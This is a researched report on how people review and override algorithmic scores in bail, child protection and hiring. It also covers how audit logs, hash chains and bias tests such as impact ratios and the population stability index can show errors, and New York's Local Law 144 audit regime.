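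On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The version later published in *The Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90% figure.

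The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and became more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. The successful group was only about six judges (10 percent of 62), so these findings about them need confirming elsewhere.

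The two studies asked different questions, although they seem to disagree about whether judges or algorithms decide better. Among Dane County defendants whose recommendation the judge did not see, the formula recommended cash bail for 36.5% and the judge demanded it from 25.2%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted that extra severity against the formula. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ordered people by risk. A ranking can put people in a useful order but have its cut-off in the wrong place, in which case a judge may improve decisions by moving the cut-off but worsen them by choosing individual exceptions. The courts and tools also differed, which may account for part of the contrast.

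### Child protection staff with a wrong score on the screen

Field researchers rarely know when a score is wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County allowed them to identify errors. For a time after the county launched its screening tool in 2016, the tool misread some nonzero database entries as zero. Staff deciding whether to investigate a family therefore sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores that should have appeared and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 referrals, most of which concerned more than one child.

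At that time, the tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting false alarms but still investigated most of them.

Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then found reason to offer services to more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Even when a case that should have had the label showed a score more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate it as if the label had been there.

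These results are encouraging, but they have two weaknesses. First, the corrected score is only the tool's own estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that staff judged the child's risk correctly, although the later offers of services suggest they often did. Second, some corrections reflect changes in what the county knew about the adults in a case.

Second, staff might have spotted the low scores or ignored them. Before the tool arrived, the county investigated 58% of cases that would have deserved the label, and afterwards it investigated 71%, which suggests that staff used the tool. But the investigation rate was about as high for deserving cases with a low score on the screen, so something besides the displayed score may have contributed to the rise.

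### Trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Their paper, *Better Together*, is unrelated to the recruitment experiments of the same name. Each weekday morning, teams of about six people discussed new reports of abuse or neglect and agreed which families to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

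The teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated the same share of families with or without it. However, among the 3,431 children whom the researchers could follow for long enough, those whose teams had access to the score later had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, an average of 0.15 per child compared with 0.21. The published standard error implies that the reduction could be anywhere between about 6% and 51%.

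Hospital visits could also fall because frightened parents avoid doctors. To check, Grimon and Mills looked at visits for cancer and Covid, which have little to do with abuse, and found no change. More likely, the teams made better choices about which families to investigate. When the score was available, children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm, and those they did investigate had more injuries in their records.

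The teams did not achieve this by following the score. The tool used families' past contact with the authorities but not the new allegation. With that history summarised on screen, teams wrote more about what the caller had just reported and which adult had custody. They also recognised when children with high scores were in little danger. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring the teams to investigate every family above a certain score would probably not have helped.

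Access to the score roughly halved the gaps in harm between Black and other children, and teams became less likely to investigate Black children with low scores. But only 3.6% of the children in the trial (about 170) were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 29%, so the evidence for these findings is much weaker than the evidence for the result on injuries.

A second trial supports the same conclusion. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a score that supervisors in Northampton County received alongside the usual records for a random selection of 4,752 child referrals. The score led to more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened.

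Real offices don't always get such results. In another large county in the western United States, staff could see the score in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accident to study about 130,000 records. When teams could see the score, they investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, but this effect faded with time. The score had no effect on higher-risk families. Vaithianathan leads the development of such tools, which makes the modest finding more credible. Like Virginia's judges, staff seem to have relied on the software less over time, whereas a common worry is that they will come to depend on it.

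### What an override rate can and cannot show

In some public offices, staff almost never override the software. Overrides were rare in Poland, where a profiling system sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. They are also rare among Spanish police officers who use VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will be violent towards her again. Judges depart from software much more often, but an override rate alone does not prove either rubber-stamping or independence.

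Neither conclusion follows. The table gives four invented examples, each with 1,000 yes-or-no results.

| System's errors | Overrides | Errors fixed | Right results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 180 |
| 200 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 140 |
| 50 | 300 | 25 | 275 | 300 |

Reviewers in the first two rows have an override rate of 3%, but those in the first row find nearly every error in a good system, while those in the second let through most of the errors in a bad one. Reviewers in the last two rows have an override rate of 30%. Those in the third row reduce the number of errors by almost a third, and those in the fourth multiply it by six.

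The rate for Poland or Spain could therefore come from either of the first two rows. Identifying the right row requires knowing how often the system was wrong, or at least how often staff would have reached the same result without it. Most offices have neither figure, but Dane County got the second from a trial that withheld recommendations at random, and Allegheny County got something close to the first from a software fault.

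Override rates also depend on how much trouble an override causes. The UK Home Office has a tool that suggests which immigration cases officials should prioritise, and officials reportedly have to give a reason only when they reject a suggestion. An official with a long queue can save time by agreeing. The records would then contain reasons for every override but not for acceptances, which an auditor would most want to check for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons in a random sample of all cases instead would remove both problems with little extra work.

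Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the fall in overrides had little to do with better or worse judgement.

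Recommendations can also make lenience safer for the person deciding. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences for judges, who can share the blame if someone they release on the software's advice commits a crime.

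An overall override rate also doesn't show which groups the overrides help or harm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in Virginia tended to depart from the sentencing score in favour of people who had a job or were married, but to give Black people longer sentences than the score indicated. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the mandatory label in a way that increased racial gaps.

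Comparing individual reviewers is useful in some places and not in others. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, some judges improved decisions with their overrides but most made them worse, so an average for the whole court would hide this difference. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, so retraining a few recruiters would probably achieve less than changing the list or the search tool they all use.

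### Information, experience, time and authority

The most consistent feature of the successful settings is that reviewers had information the software did not. Colorado's teams had the new allegation. Allegheny's staff had the phone call and the original records, which were still correct when the tool misread them. Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database. A recruiter who reads only the CV the software has already scored can add much less, unless an interview or phone call provides new information.

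But extra information does not guarantee better decisions. The 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm also had information that the algorithm lacked, but they often gave weight to the wrong parts of it. Organisations may need to tell reviewers which kinds of outside information are worth acting on, and check the results.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's staff benefited from learning to read the records before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. Among the judges, years on the bench made no difference. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Recent practice at judging cases without a score may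 be what matters, and even a long-serving employee can lose it.

Time helps if reviewers spend it on the right part of the case. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that this is why gender balance varied from month to month. But Colorado's teams had only minutes for each family, and the score did not significantly change how long they talked. One person looked up records while another took notes, and the score let the team concentrate on the new allegation. Someone also considers every child protection case that reaches the meeting and every bail case that reaches the courtroom, whereas a hiring manager may never open most applications.

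Colorado's managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not check whether they did, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. Allegheny made overrides harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, yet staff still left a third of the labelled cases uninvestigated. In both places, staff had enough authority to act on what they knew. The bail judges had more authority than anyone else in these studies, and most of them used it to make decisions less accurate than the algorithm's.

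## What audit logs record and what they can prove

De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study the software fault in Allegheny County because they had good records. Poor records limited the re-examination of New Mexico's bail score. An employer has to choose what to keep in its audit log before it knows what will go wrong.

### Reconstructing one person's rank

Suppose an applicant asks why she came 3,000th out of 10,000. To reconstruct that result and what followed from it, the employer needs all of these entries:

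| What the log contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The input data as the software used them | Did the software read her CV correctly? |
| The model version, prompt and settings | Did every applicant face the same test? |
| Her score | How did the software rate her? |
| Everyone else's scores, and the order | Who came ahead of her, and should they have? |
| The cut-off, and when someone set it | Did it move during the recruitment drive? |
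| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | Did a person consider her application? |
| Any override, with reasons | Did someone change the result, and why? |
| The rejection notice | What did the employer tell her, and when? |

The first entry needs to include the facts the tool extracted from the CV as well as the original CV. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that first extract facts from a CV, then turn them into numbers and compare them with the job description. If the first step misses a degree, the tool can produce a bad score even when the later steps work correctly. An investigator who had only the CV would see the degree and might blame the scoring.

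*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording the prompt template, the settings that affect the model's answers, and who approved each change. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank struggles to establish which version the customer used because the information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

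The comparison group is the easiest part to overlook. In an invented example, the top three of five applicants get interviews. The software misreads applicant D's employment dates and gives D five extra points.

| Applicant | Correct score | Correct rank | Score with the fault | Rank with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| B | 76 | 2 | 76 | 2 |
| C | 71 | 3 | 71 | 4 |
| D | 69 | 4 | 74 | 3 |
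| E | 64 | 5 | 64 | 5 |

Candidate C loses the interview even though the software read C's CV correctly and gave C the right score, so someone who checked only C's data would find no mistake. The log also needs to include the ranked list as it stood when the manager used it, because a withdrawal or a late application changes the order.

*Brain API* (2026) reports a small test outside hiring, on software that chooses among possible actions for AI agents. It compares two kinds of record on six questions an auditor might ask. An auditor could answer two of them from a log that held one proposal and one verdict, and all six from a record of all the candidate actions. The fuller record was also enough to work out the correct choice again in 10 out of 10 decisions. The software's designers wrote the questions themselves, but a log that omits the alternatives clearly can't show why one was chosen.

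### How a hash chain protects a log

The simplest protection is to restrict access, so that recruiters cannot edit the records of their own decisions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites American security standards that require organisations to protect audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs by how well they are protected. The lowest grade goes to logs that anyone with access can change unnoticed. Append-only storage lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them. Hash chains make changes detectable, and digital signatures let an outsider verify entries without relying on the original system.

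A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The chain works as follows:

1. The software joins the first entry to a fixed starting value, calculates the hash of the two together and stores it with the entry.
2. It joins the second entry to the first entry's hash, and calculates and stores a new hash.
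3. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and looks for the first one that differs from the stored hash.

Each entry's hash is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes C's score from 71 to 68 after a complaint, that entry no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash as well, the next entry's hash no longer matches.

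Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recalculating thousands of hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole log. With 10,000 entries, proving that one entry is in the tree takes only 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes. An applicant who had those and the final hash could confirm that the log contained her entry without seeing anyone else's.

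### What a hash chain cannot detect

Someone who controls the storage can change an entry and then recalculate every later hash, a weakness that *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges in its own design. The remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, so that the hash of a rewritten log would not match the outside copy.

An outside copy also helps against deletion. Replaying the chain alone does not show whether someone has cut the log short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. The software in *PerceptFence* (2026) accepts an empty log as valid, as well as one whose latest entries someone has removed, because the remaining links still match.

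Hashing a log cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this with two histories that leave the same log. In a hiring version of the proof, the employer handles every rejection properly in the first history. In the second, it handles those same rejections properly but also rejects 100 other people improperly and leaves them out of the log. Since the logs are identical, no check that reads only the log can establish that every rejection was proper.

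Comparing a log with a second record that the logging system doesn't control can expose missing or false entries. If the ranking log contains 9,500 rejections but the email server sent 9,600 rejection emails, someone has to account for the other 100. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries in logs that AI agents' software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software detected all 28.

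| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of its latest hash | Both, and an independent second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited an old entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone removed the latest entries | Misses it | Detects it if the outside copy covers them | Detects it if either covers them |
| Someone edited an entry and recalculated the chain | Misses it | Detects it if the outside copy is older than the edit | Detects it if either covers the entry |
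| The software never recorded an event | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the second record covers the event |
| The software recorded something false | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the second record has the true fact |

An employer can prove a claim about its process only with records that would have shown any exception, because one mismatch between the records and the claim can prove the claim false.

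### When a sound log does not answer the legal question

Even a complete and truthful log may lack the facts that a court or regulator needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) calls this a problem of evidentiary adequacy and proposes a criterion for yes-or-no questions about specific events. The record must classify the events in legally relevant terms and include the relationship between them on which the answer depends. For example, a plain log can show when a system acted, but to show whether a human was able to intervene, it would also need to record whether someone had the authority to stop the system and enough time to do so.

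Suppose the log records that the ICO's hiring manager, who only glanced at the red candidates, clicked "reject" at 14:02:07 and that the email went out a second later. Keeping those entries could help the employer meet its duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to retain the system's logs, but they would not establish meaningful human involvement. That also depends on whether the manager had opened the candidate's answers, understood the score and had authority to depart from it.

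Janssen's argument is almost true by definition, since nobody can find an answer in a record that omits the necessary facts. It is harder to know how often real logs omit them, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if they rarely did. The criterion also excludes questions of fairness. A planned experiment would give one panel of experts plain logs, another logs that also link related events, and a third logs with both links and legal categories. Janssen's July 2026 report has no results yet.

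There is some evidence that ordinary logs are not enough to explain a decision to the person it affects. American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing someone credit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that, in a working financial system, none of the software frameworks for AI agents produced records that met this duty without extra work, although most produced logs good enough to find software faults. This evidence comes from one deployment, but hiring tools could easily have the same gap, because engineers and rejected applicants need different information.

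Organisations can also fill in a form without giving a useful answer, so completed forms should not be counted as explanations. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 statements from online platforms that had restricted users' posts or accounts. EU law requires such statements to explain why the content broke the rules, but the free text in 18 of them did not. A language model did the initial coding, which Brandes checked. The statements came from a public database, so users may have received more detail.

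Automatic checks do little to prevent this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records and ran them through a standard format check. It rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record with no rule, limits or way to challenge the decision. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs of a system's actions and decisions in its list of checks for the Act. An assessor who confirmed only that such logs existed could miss the same gaps. More detailed standards on AI logging were in progress in September 2026, when an international one was a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

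### Scores that nobody can reproduce

A points-based score gives the same result whenever someone enters the same data, but a language model may not, because it usually generates its words partly at random. Suppose a model gives an applicant 69 when the pass mark is 70, and three later runs on the same CV give 68, 71 and 72. The later runs suggest that chance affected the rejection, which would be a good reason to look at the application again. They do not show that the log is false or that any of the scores is right.

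An employer can reconstruct an applicant's rank if it stored everybody's scores and recorded how the software broke ties. But it may be unable to reproduce the scores themselves. Brandes recommends that a decision record state which steps nobody can repeat, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a judgement for a calculation.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may patch or retrain a model after an organisation starts using it. An employer that logged only the product's name could not show that the same model ranked applicants in January and March. A dated version number would help, but the employer may be unable to get one. Punzi and colleagues found that companies that build recruitment tools on another supplier's model can struggle to get technical information about it. Employers that use those tools have even less. An employer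 could score the same few invented CVs every week and log the results. A lasting shift in the scores would suggest that something had changed, even if the version number stayed the same.

More detailed logs may not show why a model gave a score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, outputs, rejected plans and the agent's reasoning. But according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a provider with extensive logs may still be unable to identify which step determined a disputed decision. If a recruiting agent reads a CV, searches the web and then gives a low score, the order of those steps does not show whether the search affected the score.

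### What records have revealed in practice

The clearest example of review times comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Its system compared the treatment in each claim with a list of diagnoses, rather than ranking claims, and automatically approved some and marked others for denial. In 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that average speed.

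Cigna told reporters that the system speeds up payments and leaves doctors more time for complex cases, according to an interview broadcast by OPB. It also said that a denial does not cost patients extra if they use in-network doctors. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna called a lawsuit over the system "highly questionable". The lawsuit alleges that doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands, according to HealthLeaders. If so, 1.2 seconds is an average across each batch, and a doctor may not have looked at some claims.

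Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's records are strong evidence that its reviewers did not read the files before denying claims. The records do not show how many denials were wrong. Finding that out would require re-examining a sample of the claims. Long review times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a recruiter who kept a CV open for five minutes may have been reading it carefully or doing something else.

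Records can also be unreliable. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Eighty-seven said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 16 said their organisation had found problems in the records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. One respondent described colleagues who changed large numbers of records to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. An append-only log of those records would have preserved both sets of changes.

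No study appears to have tested whether keeping a log reduces errors in rankings or in the decisions that follow. Ojewale and colleagues built working software but did not measure its effect on decisions, Zhao did not test the proposed method, and Brandes does not claim that better records improve decisions. An employer could test this by telling a random half of its recruiters that someone will check their logged reasons, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

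### Privacy, cost and surveillance

A log that can explain one applicant's rank contains information about all the others. The employer can limit the loss of privacy by storing scores under code numbers, so that an investigator can check the order without seeing names. It can also store hashes of sensitive details instead of the details themselves, as *Mandato* (2026) proposes. A plain hash would not hide a whole-number score from 0 to 100, because anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and find the match. The software has to combine the score with a secret random value before hashing it.

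*aiAuthZ* (2026) offers a way to delete personal data without breaking the chain. The method encrypts the details, builds the chain from hashes of them, and erases the encrypted details when the retention period ends. The remaining entries still pass the check. But an investigator would then know only that the software had given someone 58, and could no longer judge whether 58 was reasonable.

Logging takes little computing time. Zhang's software recorded about 400 actions per second, so it would record 20 entries for each of 10,000 applicants in less than nine minutes. Setting up the log may take more work, because an employer may have to combine several formats. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions, but none covered all four technical layers that the paper describes as necessary.

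Staff time is the larger expense. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds writing a reason for each of 9,600 rejections would need 80 hours. Writing reasons for a random 200 would take 1 hour 40 minutes, but the other 9,400 applicants would have no written reason to challenge.

Recording how long recruiters look at each file is also a form of surveillance. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 23 people said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and some described colleagues who became less active or depressed. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. If managers treat reading time as a target, recruiters may learn to leave files open. Managers could instead use the times to decide which reviews to examine more closely, and then look at the files themselves.

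### Reasons written after the fact

A reviewer can reject someone because of a low score and invent a better reason later. Courts have long dealt with this problem in government decisions. Brandes describes a rule that the US Supreme Court restated in 2020, under which courts judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those reasons later but may not add new ones. The rule does not bind private employers, but they could apply the same principle by requiring reviewers to record their reasons before the decision takes effect.

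Brandes also proposes automatically flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. This would catch reasons written in response to a complaint, provided the date is genuine, which an outside timestamp could help establish. It would not catch a manager who rejects an applicant because of the score and types "not enough experience" five seconds later. Planted errors can sometimes expose this habit. If the manager gives that reason for a CV with ten years of relevant experience and an artificially low score, the score probably influenced the decision more than the CV did.

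## Technical tests for bias and drift, and the corrections that followed

A log can show that a manager gave a doubtful reason for rejecting one applicant, but someone has to compare results across many applicants to detect drift or bias against a group.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest test compares selection rates. Suppose that a tool advances 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 15 of 100 in another. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

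(15 ÷ 100) / (200 ÷ 1,000) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the federal employment regulator calls it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

The tool in this example fails, but if it had advanced one more person from the smaller group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have passed. The usual approximation for a 95% interval shows how uncertain the result is:

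0.75 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/15 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/1,000))

This gives a range of about 0.46 to 1.22, so the tool might select the smaller group at less than half the rate of the larger, or slightly favour it. With ten times as many applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the range would be about 0.64 to 0.87. That would be strong evidence that the tool selects the two groups at different rates, although the true ratio could still be on either side of 0.8.

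For a ranking, the impact ratio also depends on the cut-off. If an employer ranks 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio at the median is 1. But if the employer interviews the top 400, and these are 260 men and 140 women, the ratio at the cut-off it actually uses is 0.54.

### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates, like the parity ratio at Jobindex, do not take account of who was suitable. Error rates make a closer comparison:

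- False negative rate for a group = suitable people rejected ÷ all suitable people in the group
- False positive rate for a group = unsuitable people advanced ÷ all unsuitable people in the group

In hiring, a high false negative rate harms applicants because the software overlooks qualified people more often. In a fraud check, where the software selects people for investigation, a false positive puts an honest claimant under suspicion.

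A calibration test checks whether a score means the same thing in each group. If 60% of claims with a certain score contain an error in one group, about 60% of claims with that score should contain one in the other. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) should be the same for every group *g*, where *Y* = 1 means that the claim contains an error, *S* is the score and *G* is the group.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still produce very different error rates, as this invented example shows:

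| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims marked high risk | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| High-risk claims with an error | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Low-risk claims with an error | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Correct claims | 600 | 720 |
| Correct claims marked high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

"High risk" indicates the same chance of error in both groups, but people with correct claims are three times as likely to be investigated in group A as in the other group. This is because errors are more common in group A (40% compared with 28%). When such rates differ, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The organisation has to choose which kind of equality matters most for its decision.

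Both measures require outcome data, which employers lack for the people they reject. That is one reason bias audits in hiring rely heavily on impact ratios.

### Measuring drift

The population stability index compares the distribution of scores at two times and also needs no outcomes. An analyst divides the scores into bands and calculates:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of people in band *i* when the organisation tested the tool, and *a*ᵢ is the share now. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change.

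| Score band | Share when tested | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Total | | | 0.105 |

The result is just over 0.1, so the employer should look into it. The applicants may be better this year, or they may have started using chatbots to write CVs that the tool ranks highly. The index can't show which explanation is right. It can also stay at zero while the tool becomes less useful, for example if the job changes but the applicants do not.

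The Covid pandemic caused drift in a model used in hospitals. The model, made by the medical records software company Epic Systems, warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, which works out to about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

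Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average. The hospital could not tell from the alert count alone how many were justified. But nurses and doctors can't respond properly to twice as many warnings per patient, so the hospital had a reason to act before it knew the model's new error rate.

### New York's yearly bias audits

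New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

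New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer whose recruiters give equal weight to the score and an interview could conclude that the law does not apply.

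The auditor, who must be independent, calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. For a tool that gives scores, the "selection rate" is the share of a group that scores above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 1 for the employer whose top 400 had a ratio of 0.54. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless other discrimination law prevents it.

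For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

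Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits, and found 116 in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, though none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues found had 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a 4% failure rate would produce roughly one low ratio per report.

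Missing data make even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *x* people are unknown, that group's selection rate lies between these limits:

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

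In the example with 15 selected out of 100, adding 50 unknown applicants means the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 43%, and the impact ratio from 0.5 to about 2.2. On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits that disclosed how many people were unknown could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

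Some audits may have had no connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

### Who checks the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

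Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants can rarely see anything to complain about. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) points out that structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints cannot. The Comptroller recommended broader reviews of this kind and more use of the city's technical experts. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

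Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decisions were an early focus. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law as of 2025.

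Other states have not copied the compulsory audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, focuses on notices. It also lets courts consider evidence of bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test and keep the results.

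### Following applicants through the whole process

An audit of the ranking software alone can miss bias that arises before or after it ranks people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds candidates for employers. Its staff choose search terms, then pick a shortlist from the list that a commercial platform returns.

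Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable results. But for jobs in the middle of the salary range, women's impact ratio was 0.786, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, based on only 285 records. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Impact ratios cannot detect that kind of exclusion because they compare only people in the data.

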